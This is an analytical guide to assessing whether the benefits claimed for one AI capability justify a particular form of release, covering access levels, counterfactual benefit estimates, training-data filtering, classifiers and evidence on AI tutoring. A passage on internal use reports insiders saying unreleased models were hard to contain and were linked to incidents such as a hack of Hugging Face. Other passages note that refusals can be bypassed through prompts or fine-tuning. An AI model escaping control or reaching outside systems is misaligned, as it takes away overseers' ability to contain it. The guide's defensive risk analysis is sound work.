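# Assessing Whether Claimed Benefits Justify Releasing a Specific AI Capability

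## What a capability release decision is and why benefits are argued in bulk

A capability release decision is an AI company's choice about whether to make one of a trained model's abilities available, to whom and in what form. A single model may be able to hold a conversation, write software, imitate a voice and find security flaws in other companies' programs. The company can offer all of these abilities to everyone, keep them all for its own staff, or offer some and withhold others. Companies make nearly all of these decisions themselves, but California now requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they deploy a new frontier model, so outsiders can check at least part of the reasoning.

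### Models, capabilities and releases

"Frontier model" is a loose name for the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. The Californian statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines it more precisely, as a foundation model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A foundation model is one that learned from a broad body of data, produces general output and adapts to many different tasks. The threshold measures the computation used in training rather than what the model can do. A small model that only clones voices falls outside the definition, but a decision to release it raises the same questions.

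*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, defines capabilities as the tasks or functions a system can perform, and how competently it performs them, in specific conditions. For a release decision, one capability is something a person can describe and test separately from the rest. Copying a voice from a short recording qualifies, but "audio" is too broad because it also includes transcription and music.

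"Release" has more than one meaning. Bengio and colleagues use "deployment" for putting a finished system, with its interface and tools, into use, and "model release" for giving others access to the underlying model. The Californian law uses "deploy" for both. Under that law, a developer deploys a frontier model when it lets outsiders use, change or copy it, or build it into other programs, though lending it to an outside evaluator does not count. Under each definition, people who could not use a capability before now can. Use inside the company is another option. The same law requires large developers to review their risk assessments before extensive internal use, and to send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from it.

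### The range of release options

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides release into six levels, replacing the common division into open and closed. The levels are drawn from systems that developers had publicized between 2018 and 2022. Five of them are states a model can be in, and the table shows what each of the five allows.

| Release option | Who can use the model | What outsiders can inspect | What outsiders can alter | Can the developer reverse it? |
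|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | The developer's staff, or some of them | Only what the developer publishes | Nothing | Yes |
| Hosted access | People using the developer's own app or website | Answers to their own requests | Nothing | Yes, by closing accounts or the service |
| API access (an interface for other software) | Programmers, and the users of what they build | Answers in bulk, which allows some research | Sometimes the model's behavior, through fine-tuning on the developer's terms | Yes, in the same way |
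| Downloadable (open weights) | Anyone with the file and enough hardware | The weights, meaning the model's numerical parameters | Everything in the model, safeguards included | No |
| Fully open | The same people | Weights, training data, code and documentation | Everything, and they can try to rebuild the model | No |

The sixth level, gradual or staged release, is a way of moving through the others over time. OpenAI used it in 2019 for the language model GPT-2, publishing four increasingly powerful sizes over nine months while it and outside partners studied the possible harms. At every level between fully closed and fully open, the developer also chooses whether to give access only to selected people (gated access) or to the public. Solaiman points out that gating works poorly for downloads because someone with permission can pass the file on.

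Governance researchers group hosted and API services under the term structured access, in which people use the model through a service that the developer can monitor, restrict and withdraw. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that regulators run the tiers of access instead of developers, but it still uses Solaiman's levels as a point of comparison. Bengio and colleagues use a slightly finer scale that separates plain API access from API access with fine-tuning. Solaiman classed the language model BLOOM as fully open, but they put it one level lower because its license restricts what people may do with it. Someone comparing two releases should therefore check the actual permissions rather than rely on the label.

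*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places the limit of reversibility at the point where weights become downloadable. Sites that host model files can take them down, and Bengio and colleagues think this hinders casual misusers, but anyone who has already saved a copy keeps it, and the developer cannot make that person install a later fix. A plan to keep a release reversible can also fail. Stability AI meant to begin with hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion, but the weights leaked 12 days later. Even a successful withdrawal of a hosted service only partly reverses the release. It stops new use, but the forged recordings people have already made stay in circulation, as does any smaller model that a rival has trained on the service's answers.

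How many people will use a capability depends on more than its place on this range. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes availability from access, which depends on cost, ease of use and usefulness for the task. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was free to download, but running it locally took at least eight specialized processors at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the servers. A hosted chatbot with closed weights needs only a browser. Ease of use also helps people who cause harm, and simple apps built on image generators have let minors make sexual deepfakes of other minors. An estimate of benefit or harm therefore has to start from how many people, and what kinds of people, will be able to use the capability, and the labels "open" and "closed" are poor guides to that.

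### The bundled claim

The California legislature opened its statute with a finding that AI could bring "advances in medicine, wildfire forecasting and prevention, and climate science". This is reasonable as a remark about the whole field. It becomes a bundled claim when someone uses it to defend one product, crediting a single capability with the benefits of all AI progress. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came close to doing this. The Independent reported that he answered critics of Sora 2, the company's short-video product, by pointing to the capital OpenAI needs for AI that can do science.

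Only some AI systems may help cure diseases, so it doesn't follow that releasing an image generator would help cure them just because it is AI. Bengio and colleagues list AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, under a different type of AI from image generators such as Midjourney and video generators such as Sora. A laboratory working with AlphaFold 3 is not affected when a company holds back a video tool unless something connects the two, and the bundled claim doesn't identify any such connection.

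The gap also shows up as a difference between two subtractions. Let W stand for how well things go for people. The bundled claim measures

W(world with AI) − W(world without AI),

while the decision turns on

W(this capability released in this way) − W(the same world without that release).

Total benefits can be enormous even when the benefit of a particular release is zero or negative. A release's counterfactual benefit includes only what would not occur, or would occur later, without it. Critics likewise cannot blame one voice tool for every danger of advanced AI. Arguments for openness in general also need to be tested against the particular release. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) grants that published weights bring clear benefits and help safety research, but argues that each release of weights needs its own cost-benefit analysis because it is irreversible.

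### A serious calculation in bulk

Some arguments about the benefits of progress as a whole are careful and quantitative. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) asks whether faster science is good for the world if the same science will soon let small groups engineer deadly viruses. He compares the world as it is with one in which all science stops for a year. The pause leaves people with somewhat lower incomes and worse health later on, but it also delays by a year the period in which such attacks become feasible, which Clancy calls the time of perils.

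A simplified version fits on a few lines. Picture a parent whose child will be born just as the perils begin. Let U be the value of a life and d the extra yearly chance of dying in an engineered pandemic. One more year of science exposes the child to one more year of peril, and if the child dies the grandchild is never born, so the cost is 2dU. The benefits arrive slowly and reach only the grandchild, whose life improves by a fraction x through higher income and y through better health. Science is worth having if

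2dU < (x + y)U, that is, if d < (x + y)/2.

Clancy puts x at 0.125% and y at 0.261%, which gives a limit of about 0.2% a year. This is a break-even analysis, a calculation of how large an unknown would have to be to change the decision.

In the full model, Clancy assumes that a discovery takes 20 years to become a working technology and another 54 to reach the average person on Earth, 74 in all, while the perils start in about 15 years. Losing a year of science cuts technology-driven growth from 1% to 0.75% for one year, and Clancy attributes about 56% of gains in life expectancy to science. The risk estimates come from a tournament in which biosecurity specialists debated with superforecasters, people with a proven record on short-term questions. Clancy interprets the specialists' answers as an added yearly risk of death of 0.0385%, and the superforecasters' as 0.0021%. The break-even level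 is between 0.13% and 0.15%, well above both. On Clancy's preferred estimate, a dollar spent on science does about 60 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year.

Extinction risk could overturn this conclusion. At the specialists' implied risk of about 1 in 4,375 a year, pausing science is better if the long-run future is worth more than roughly 100 to 500 years of the whole world's present well-being. At the superforecasters' 1 in 625,000, the future would have to be worth some 19,000 to 91,000 such years. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, partly because the specialists also seem pessimistic about unrelated disasters such as asteroid strikes. Clancy puts the chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk at about 6%.

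Even if all of this is right, a company cannot use it to decide whether to release a voice cloner. The model estimates the value of an average year of all science, and an average can be high while some of its parts do harm. If 99 projects each do one unit of good and the hundredth does 20 units of damage, the total is 79, and dropping the hundredth raises it to 99. Clancy allows for such parts and names experiments that make viruses more dangerous as an exception to the general advice. The model also makes the wrong comparison for a release, where the alternative is usually to offer the same AI system with narrower access, because it has no term for who gets access to what. It covers only biological perils. Clancy leaves out risks from advanced AI, partly because progress there comes mainly from companies outside the academic system he is studying.

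### Why developers argue in bulk

One good reason developers have to argue for benefits in bulk is that research is hard to divide. The mathematician John von Neumann argued in 1955, in a passage Clancy quotes, that helpful and dangerous methods are so close together in every field that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". This is true of much of modern AI. The same network design, the transformer, improved translation, image recognition and speech recognition. But by the time a company is deciding on release, it has already done the research and keeps the results either way. If it decides against release, it loses what outsiders would have added, such as finding flaws or adapting the model to a neglected language. Von Neumann also conceded that secrecy can keep helpful and dangerous techniques apart for perhaps five years. Clancy replies that a few years' head start for protective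 technologies, which is the aim of differential technology development, could be worth a great deal.

Building a leading system also costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and income from a frivolous product can pay for a serious one. This is a real link between the two products, which bundled claims usually lack. But it would justify any profitable product unless someone checks how much the product earns after its own computing costs, where that money goes, and whether something less harmful would have raised it.

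General-purpose models are the hardest case because one set of weights may contain both the chemistry a student needs and the chemistry a poisoner wants. How well developers can separate these capabilities depends partly on how they release the model. A hosted service can refuse one kind of request and answer the rest, but people who download the weights can remove the refusals. The argument that the capabilities must be released together is therefore much stronger for open weights than for an API, and it is as much a reason against publishing the weights as for it.

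Some benefits come from uses nobody foresaw. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’*, Altman recalls that OpenAI offered an API because it could not work out what product to build. He adds that the company had earlier released GPT-2's weights "and not that much had happened". An assessor who demanded a full list of benefits in advance would probably have undervalued that API. But the same access also allows unforeseen misuse, and the example supports access that is wide, easy and revocable, as an API's is.

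### The order of an assessment

It takes seven steps to get from a bundled claim to a decision about one capability, and their order matters because each step uses the results of the earlier ones.

1. Define the capability in terms that someone could test, and list the release options to compare, internal use among them.
2. Test the benefit. Trace the downstream benefit from the release through each step that other people would have to take, and subtract whatever would happen anyway.
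3. Estimate the marginal risk, the harm the release adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools.
4. Weigh the two for each release option separately, with a break-even analysis where a number is missing.
5. Decide what should come first, for example whether the people who defend against a misuse need the capability, or some other protection, before everyone else gets it.
6. Stage the release, so that each widening of access produces evidence for the next.
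7. Review the decision on a date and against findings fixed beforehand, while the developer can still narrow access. After the weights are public, a review can change only the next release.

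## Defining the capability and the release options to compare

An assessment begins with a decision statement of a page or so, which describes what the company proposes to release and what it could do instead. For the proposal and each alternative, the statement names the capability, who will be able to use it, the form of access and the safeguards. "Editing photographs of real people, open to all users" is a good description because a tester can try it, and it is fairly clear who would gain from it and who might get hurt. "An image model" is too broad, since the same model may be used to restore a torn wedding photograph and to make a fake nude of a classmate, and nobody can put one figure on the benefit of both.

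Restrictions need the same precision. Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026) argue in *The time window before biological AI spreads* that a decision to hold back a biological model should be based on a function that evaluators have tested, because a model family or brand name is "too blunt" a basis. Naming the function lets a company keep the restriction narrow and lift it more easily.

### Writing out the options

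The statement should compare the proposal with at least three alternatives, including internal use only and no release. For a photo editor, the list might look like this.

| Option | Who can use it | Form of access | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed release | Anyone with an account | The company's own app | The app refuses sexual edits and checks each finished picture |
| Background edits only | Anyone with an account | The same app | The app leaves faces and bodies as they are |
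| Vetted professionals | Archives and photo studios whose identity the company has checked | An API | The company logs every edit and can close an account |
| Internal use only | Named staff | Internal tools | Logs, and a rule against publishing edited pictures of real people |
| No release | Nobody, staff included | None | Security for the stored weights |

Allowing only background edits is the most informative alternative to compare, because the proposal differs from it only in adding edits to faces and bodies. If customers mainly want to remove lamp posts and parked cars from holiday pictures, background editing gives them nearly all of the benefit, and the case for the proposal rests on what the face and body edits add. Comparing full release only with no release hides this by crediting the disputed edits with the value of the whole product, as a bundled claim does on a larger scale.

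The form of access includes price, hardware and interface. Solaiman and colleagues compared two hosted services in early 2025 and found that a million tokens (words or pieces of words) of output cost $1.10 from DeepSeek v3 and $30 from GPT-4. High prices can discourage people who want to produce harmful material in bulk, but they also shut out researchers with little money, and free credits help both groups. With open weights, the number of people able to use the model can also grow after release. Running the full DeepSeek v3 took processors worth about $256,000, but developers trained small models to imitate R1, a reasoning model built from v3, and these could run on a personal computer. So the statement for a downloadable model should describe both the file the company plans to publish and the cheaper versions other people are likely to make.

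### Starting from the goal of the release

A company can find more alternatives by asking what the release is for. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) does this for open weights. The main arguments for publishing a model are that outsiders can evaluate it, useful progress speeds up and control over AI spreads to more people. The paper looks for less risky ways to reach each goal. Auditors and researchers can get structured access suited to their work. Developers can collaborate with outside teams under secure conditions. Democratic oversight of development decisions can spread control without releasing the weights.

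Seger and colleagues concede that these substitutes have shortcomings, and Solaiman and colleagues describe advantages of running a model locally that a hosted service cannot replace. People who run a model on their own machines can keep sensitive data to themselves, use the same version for as long as they like and alter it without permission. If a company wants to publish its photo editor's weights so that researchers can test whether the editor handles dark skin badly, research access would be enough. An ordinary API would not be enough if the purpose is to let a hospital process pictures of patients without sending them to anyone, and the statement should record that loss instead of treating the API as equivalent to published weights.

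Seger and colleagues say that a risk assessment for open weights has to cover what the model could do after others fine-tune it (train it further). The capability statement would then describe what a determined user could get the model to do, which may be well beyond what it does at release.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Some alternatives work only if a company can remove one ability and leave the rest. The earliest way to try this is to filter the training data. The most thorough public test with open weights is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text about dangerous biology. They used a list of keywords to flag suspect documents. In the stronger version, they deleted every flagged document, about 8% of the documents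 in the main phase of training. In a milder version, they used a small classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) to recheck the flagged documents for the final phase and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

The team measured how much dangerous knowledge the filtering had removed by using questions about biology that relates to weapons but is harmless in itself. The filtered models did no better than chance when the team scored each possible answer separately. They did somewhat better when they could pick from a list, perhaps because they could guess from the wording. The team found no loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading. The filtered models also remained ignorant of the missing subject through 10,000 steps of further training on it, more than ten times what safeguards added after training had withstood.

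A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody supplies with the question, and no defense the team tried withstood every combination of attacks. The model's ability to use supplied information can be an advantage in a hosted service. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep sensitive material in a separate database and connect the model to it only for trusted users.

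Filtering can also remove individual tokens instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as the related subject they wanted to keep. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. After token filtering, it was only as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less compute. With document filtering, the factor was about 30. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss on questions about biology or other subjects. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, but the largest model was far smaller than a frontier system. Neither team removed a capability that was actually dangerous.

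This evidence is about knowledge. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text got models that were sometimes easier to misuse, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the difference lies in what each behavior requires. A recipe depends on precise facts that appear in few documents, while a willingness to insult people doesn't depend on any particular fact. Much of photo editing probably also depends little on particular facts. Leaving sexual images out of the training data might reduce one kind of abuse, but a model could still learn from ordinary photographs how to forge a picture of a politician in handcuffs.

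### What biological models lost

Developers have filtered the training data of biological AI models that thousands of people use. Evo 2's developers trained the open-weight DNA model on about 9 trillion letters of genetic code but left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. According to Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, the model produced "effectively random" sequences when testers asked for proteins of disease-causing viruses. Researchers could still use it to design viruses that attack only bacteria (16 of the 285 designs they tested worked), and other teams have applied it to Alzheimer's risk and livestock genetics.

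Filtering the training data also made Evo 2 worse at predictions about human viruses. This affects scientists who study those viruses, since somebody working on a vaccine might want the predictions as much as somebody planning an attack. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* lists biosafety among the constraints on using general biological models in virology, and presents LucaVirus, a specialist model, as an alternative. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* says that filtering in open biological models slows or deters misuse but doesn't block it, because further training can restore part of what the developers removed.

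### Refusals and classifiers

A developer can instead leave the knowledge in the model and train it to decline certain requests. This takes few resources and changes little else, but Rathi and Radford report that people can get past refusals with carefully chosen prompts or fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a stronger method related to refusal training that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material. The two worked about equally well until someone altered the model. Even further training on harmless encyclopedia text then quickly undid the circuit breaking, while the filtered models still lacked the knowledge. Refusals therefore add little protection when the weights are open. They do combine well with filtering, since Rathi and Radford found that token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered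 ones did.

Hosted services can add classifiers that check what users ask and what the model answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested such a system on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, the chat service of the AI company Anthropic. The system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. Stronger protection doesn't always require more computing, however. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compared four designs while human testers tried to defeat them. The best design first ran a lightweight check on the model's internal activity, then a stronger classifier. It needed the least computing of the four, and testers found the fewest serious weaknesses per thousand queries in it.

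How much safeguards hinder users depends heavily on which requests the company blocks. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it redirected almost all biology questions to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company knew this would frustrate legitimate biologists but wanted people in other fields to have the model. Anthropic said at launch that its safeguards, which also covered areas such as cybersecurity, triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

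An average like this can mislead an assessor. If 1% of sessions concern biology and a classifier blocks all of them, a biologist loses all use of the model even though the average loss is only 1%. The statement should therefore report the loss separately for each group that needs the capability. Programmers were another such group when Anthropic restored Fable 5 with a new cybersecurity classifier after temporarily withdrawing it. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* that the new classifier flagged harmless coding and debugging more often.

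The safeguards also hindered outside testers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test questions or sent them to the weaker model. Some testers also withheld their private questions because Anthropic required users to let the company keep prompts and answers for 30 days. Safeguards like these reduce the harm a release might do, but they also limit the evidence outsiders can gather about it.

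### Narrower products and vetted users

Sometimes a company can leave out one feature and release the rest. A voice product, for example, can offer preset voices but not copy the voice in a customer's recording. *Protein Set Transformer* mentions that the public web server for AlphaFold 3 does not make predictions for certain viral proteins. That restriction applies only to the server, though, and anyone who has the underlying weights can build the feature back in.

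A separate specialist model can serve people whose requests a general model has to refuse. It may also restore the capabilities that the general model's developers removed, so it needs its own decision statement. Protein Set Transformer's developers judged the risk of their model, which is used to study viruses, to be low partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in its training data infect humans. That figure is relevant, but it describes only the training data and would be more convincing alongside a test of the model's outputs, like the one Evo 2's developers ran.

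Vetting users limits who gets a capability without reducing the capability itself. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos 5, which it made available to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas. Two release options for the same weights can differ greatly in benefit and harm, and a statement that names only the model leaves out this difference. Restricted access can still bring substantial benefits. Roughly 50 partner organizations found more than 10,000 serious software flaws with an earlier model in the same program, according to Trump and colleagues.

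That program worked through large security teams that already had close ties to Anthropic. Trump and colleagues doubt this approach would suit biology, where experts are spread across hospitals, universities and public-health laboratories around the world. If a company defines "trusted" by prestige or existing contracts, it shuts out many people who could reduce the risk. Trump and colleagues would rather base trust on a person's role, competence, accountability and safeguards. A statement that refers to "vetted users" is therefore incomplete until the company writes down the criteria and who applies them.

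### How far von Neumann's objection holds

In 1955, in passages that Clancy quotes, John von Neumann argued that the parts of technology are so intertwined that, in the long run, holding back one harmful branch would require ending all technological progress. He thought that any division into useful and harmful subjects would probably break down within a decade. If the same were true of releases, a company could only publish everything or nothing, and most of the options in a decision statement would not really be available.

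He is largely right where the useful act and the harmful act are the same. A programmer repairing a security flaw and a thief exploiting it both have to find it first, which is one reason classifiers flag honest debugging. Predictions about human viruses are similar. He also seems right about finished models. Rathi and Radford conclude from earlier research that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has learned it, so a company that wants to cleanly separate useful from harmful capabilities in an open-weight model has to plan for that before training starts.

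Rivals make the objection stronger, because secrecy may now delay others by much less than von Neumann's five years. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) put open-weight models only six to twelve months behind closed ones. A single company that holds back a capability may gain a year or less before somebody else publishes it.

But his argument was about prohibiting invention in the long run, and a release decision only settles who can use the result and how. Medicine and biology are closely intertwined, yet Rathi and Radford removed most of one with no noticeable damage to the other. Separating capabilities in a product is easier still, since building an app that leaves faces alone takes no breakthrough. The practical question is how long a separation has to last to be worthwhile. Even a few months can be worth having if somebody uses them to strengthen defenses, but they are worth little otherwise.

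### Why withholding also carries risk

Some people inside the leading companies dispute that internal use and no release are safe defaults. In the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be released safely. The report drew on more than two dozen sources, who described debates over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only and whether to train new ones at all.

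Anthropic answered, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Staff still give the model work, and it may reach other people's systems while doing it. According to Mills, unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts model files. The sources also said that the strongest models were difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Restricting access to employees deals with malicious customers but does much less about a model that its own developers cannot control.

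Keeping a model secret also has drawbacks. Outsiders can't test it, and the company may be the only one to profit from it. Trump and colleagues warn that a pause before release can become a "moat" against competitors or a way to move important decisions out of public view. Several of the employees who spoke to Axios feared that executives would choose profit over safety, a concern that applies as much to internal use as to a launch.

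A company can share what a model produces without sharing the model. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and everyone can now read the proof. Some insiders told Axios that frontier models might stay inside the companies for good while outsiders use narrower products for science, mathematics or office work. When the claimed benefit is a discovery, the decision statement should include the option of sharing the results without releasing the model.

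The internal option therefore needs as full a description as any public one, including which staff may use the model, for what work, with what internet access, and who can stop it. If the company cannot make even internal use safe, "no release" has to mean switching the model off for everyone, or not training it.

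## Testing whether the claimed benefit is real and needs this release

Once the options are written down, the assessor can test the benefit the company claims. The claim holds only if people end up better off and the release is the reason. It can fail on either point even if the technology works as advertised, because other people usually have to take several more steps before a working model improves anyone's health or education.

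### Sorting the claim

Most claims fall into one of five kinds, and each kind calls for different evidence.

| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence that would support it | Alternative to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct use | A patient who can no longer speak talks in a copy of their old voice | Users are better off in trials, outside the company's own tests | Existing products, or a narrower version |
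| Step towards later research | Chemists use a model to choose drug candidates | Named research groups need it, and it leads to results they would otherwise miss | Access for researchers only |
| Protection against harm | A hospital finds and repairs flaws in its software | Repaired flaws | Access for defenders only |
| Revenue for other work | A video app pays for scientific computing, as OpenAI argued for Sora | Profit after computing costs, and a commitment on how to spend it | A less harmful product, or investors |
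| Learning from deployment | The company sees how people misuse a feature | A written question that only wider use can answer | A small trial with paid testers |

Sorting claims by type keeps a company from supporting one kind of claim with evidence for another. If an app contributes to science through the money it earns, the assessor needs to see financial accounts, not examples of what AI has done for biology. Claims about protection tend to omit the last step needed to make people safer. A flaw in a hospital's software remains dangerous until someone writes a fix and the hospital installs it, so the number of flaws found only partly measures safety.

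Learning from deployment is the easiest benefit to claim because any release teaches the company something. The company should write down what it wants to find out and how the answer would change its plans. If it would follow the same plan whatever the answer, the knowledge has no value for the decision.

### Writing out the chain

The assessor then lists every step between the release and a person who benefits, and names who has to act at each one. For a model that designs drug molecules, the steps might be as follows.

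1. The company gives chemists access to the model.
2. Chemists who lack an equally good tool start using it.
3. They find a promising molecule that they would have missed or found later.
4. The molecule proves safe and effective in human trials.
5. A regulator approves the drug.
6. Doctors prescribe it to patients who can afford it.

Each link needs evidence that it has held before, with this capability or a similar one. A developer's own tests are a weak substitute for results in ordinary use. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute) describes a tool from the medical-software company Epic that warns doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

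The assessor also asks what the people at each link would do without the release. They might use an older method, wait for a rival's model, or manage with one of the narrower options in the decision statement. If a rival will offer the same capability in six months, the release brings the benefit forward by six months at most.

Finally, factors such as money, trained staff and official permission limit how much gets through each link. If the capability doesn't ease the tightest limit, most of the improvement may never reach anyone.

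A long chain of steps can be unlikely to succeed even when each step is likely to. If each of the six steps has an 80% chance of succeeding once the previous ones have, the whole chain has about a 26% chance (0.8^6). People who read a plausible story rarely do this calculation, and they often find a longer, more detailed story more convincing.

### A formula for the benefit

A simple formula puts the answers together:

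B = N × g × p × s.

B is the counterfactual benefit, N the number of people reached, g the average gain per person if the chain holds, p the probability that it holds, and s the share of the gain that is due to this release. Sometimes the same benefit would arrive later anyway. Then it is easier to count the time gained:

B = n × g × p × T,

where n is the number of people reached per year, g is the gain to each of them, and T is how many years sooner the benefit arrives. An assessor should use s or T for a given substitute and never both, since that would subtract the same substitute twice.

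Suppose a company wants to release a free math tutor and announces that 10 million students will each gain four months of progress. That would be 40 million months of learning. The assessor, in this invented case, finds that only 2 million of the students who sign up keep using the tutor. The four months came from exercises that students did with the tutor open, and on tests without it they were one month ahead. The trial took place in well-staffed schools, so the assessor gives the result a 50% chance of holding elsewhere. Three quarters of the regular users would otherwise have used a similar free tutor, which leaves a share of 25%. The benefit is now

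2,000,000 × 1 month × 0.5 × 0.25 = 250,000 months.

The corrected estimate of 250,000 months of learning is 160 times smaller than the headline figure of 40 million. No single correction accounts for most of the reduction, since the four corrections divided the estimate by five, four, two and four. The remaining benefit is still worth having, and the release may be a good idea, but a harm that seemed trivial compared with the headline figure might now matter to the decision.

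The assessor should repeat the calculation for the narrower options and for groups whose circumstances differ. If the rival tutors work only in English, the share for students who learn in Swahili may be close to 100%. If a version that gives hints but never finished answers would bring 240,000 of the 250,000 months, the finished answers add only 10,000, and they might even reduce learning if students copy them.

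These inputs will usually be rough, so each needs a range and a reason. Even a rough calculation is useful because it shows which input matters most and gives critics something to check and dispute, unlike a claim such as "This will transform education."

### When something else is the bottleneck

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed of its effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on progress in capabilities. They give the example of medicine, where some people predict that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease, while others reply that clinical trials are the bottleneck and that faster drug discovery won't shorten them.

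How much a faster search for molecules helps patients depends on what is delaying new drugs. If finding a molecule takes three years and testing it takes seven, a model that halves the search time brings the drug to patients a year and a half sooner, which is a real gain even though testing is the longer stage. But if hospitals can't run more trials and good candidates are already waiting, another molecule benefits patients only if it is better than the one it displaces.

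Kapoor and colleagues regard finding a bottleneck as "only the *starting point*" of the analysis. They want to know what prevents drug developers from testing more in computer simulations and how regulators might change. Someone assessing a release can similarly ask the company who will widen the bottleneck and when. A company that wants to speed up cures might achieve more by paying for trials than by releasing another model to chemists.

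Their view about pace is a founding thesis of a new research organization, and they plan to measure the benefits and harms but don't claim to have done so yet. The thesis is most relevant to research claims and to uses inside schools, hospitals and other large institutions. It is less relevant to a blind person using an app to read a menu, who doesn't need a hospital or a ministry to reorganize first.

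In music, the bottleneck is instead people's willingness to listen. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that the streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. Such tracks make up more than half of all new tracks on peak days but only 1–3% of listening. Deezer also found that up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning someone faked the listening, usually to collect royalties. If that rate still applied, genuine listening to AI tracks could be as low as 0.15–0.45% of all streams.

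Poor sound quality doesn't seem to be the reason, since 97% of the 9,000 people in a survey Deezer commissioned could not tell AI songs from a human one in a blind test. A music company that measured its benefit by the number or realism of its tracks would therefore get a large figure that has little to do with how much listeners gain.

However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to AI music. Deezer removes these tracks from its recommendations and editorial playlists, which must reduce how often people hear them. It also sells the technology it uses to detect them. Streaming figures also don't measure the pleasure someone gets from making a song for a friend's birthday that they never upload. The strongest argument for a music generator may be its benefit to the people who make songs with it, and a survey of those people would test that better than streaming figures do.

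### Doing better work and learning more

The invented tutor lost three quarters of its effect when students had to work without it, and researchers have found a similar gap in real experiments. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys et al., 2026), written for a Stanford University project, reviews research relevant to American schools. AI improved students' math practice, programming projects and writing while they had access to it, but the effects were mixed when they later worked on their own. Tutoring tools that explained the reasoning step by step showed more promise than general-purpose chatbots.

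Only 20 of the more than 800 papers available to Fesler and colleagues gave strong evidence of cause and effect. Many of the studies they reviewed took place outside the United States, involved adults or lasted as little as 20 minutes. The project's update, AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), reports that the number of causal studies had grown to 52 by November. Five of the new studies tested tools for students in American schools, a group missing from the causal studies in the earlier review. The update still warns against generalizing the findings to all American schools.

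*Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that those 52 studies came from a collection of 1,686 papers, so about 3% could test whether AI caused an improvement. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. A company could cite well over a thousand papers on AI in education without citing one that tests its claim. The small share of causal studies isn't evidence that AI fails to help, since many of the other papers may have addressed different questions.

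Summaries of research can mislead in the same way. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit of papers that combine the results of many studies of AI in education. All 39 papers were positive, but the auditors found serious flaws that peer review had missed. *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess* (Sawchuk, 2026) reports that, according to a new review, such papers are fatally flawed. Combining studies makes a result more precise, but it doesn't remove a flaw they share, such as testing students while they can still use the AI.

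In *The education of an AI skeptic*, the economist David Deming (2026) writes that the few good studies available in January 2026 clearly showed harm to learning when students used AI without guidelines or guardrails. By November, after reading more than 75 studies, most of them randomized trials, he had found some cause for optimism. An assessment from January could have been right at the time and out of date by the end of the year, which is a reason to record the date of the evidence next to each estimate.

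Deming and the Stanford reviewers agree that a tool's design matters a great deal, which makes the evidence useful for judging one capability at a time. A company that wants to offer finished essays to teenagers cannot justify that feature by citing a trial of a tutor that refuses to write them, even if both use the same model.

### The enzyme that two groups found

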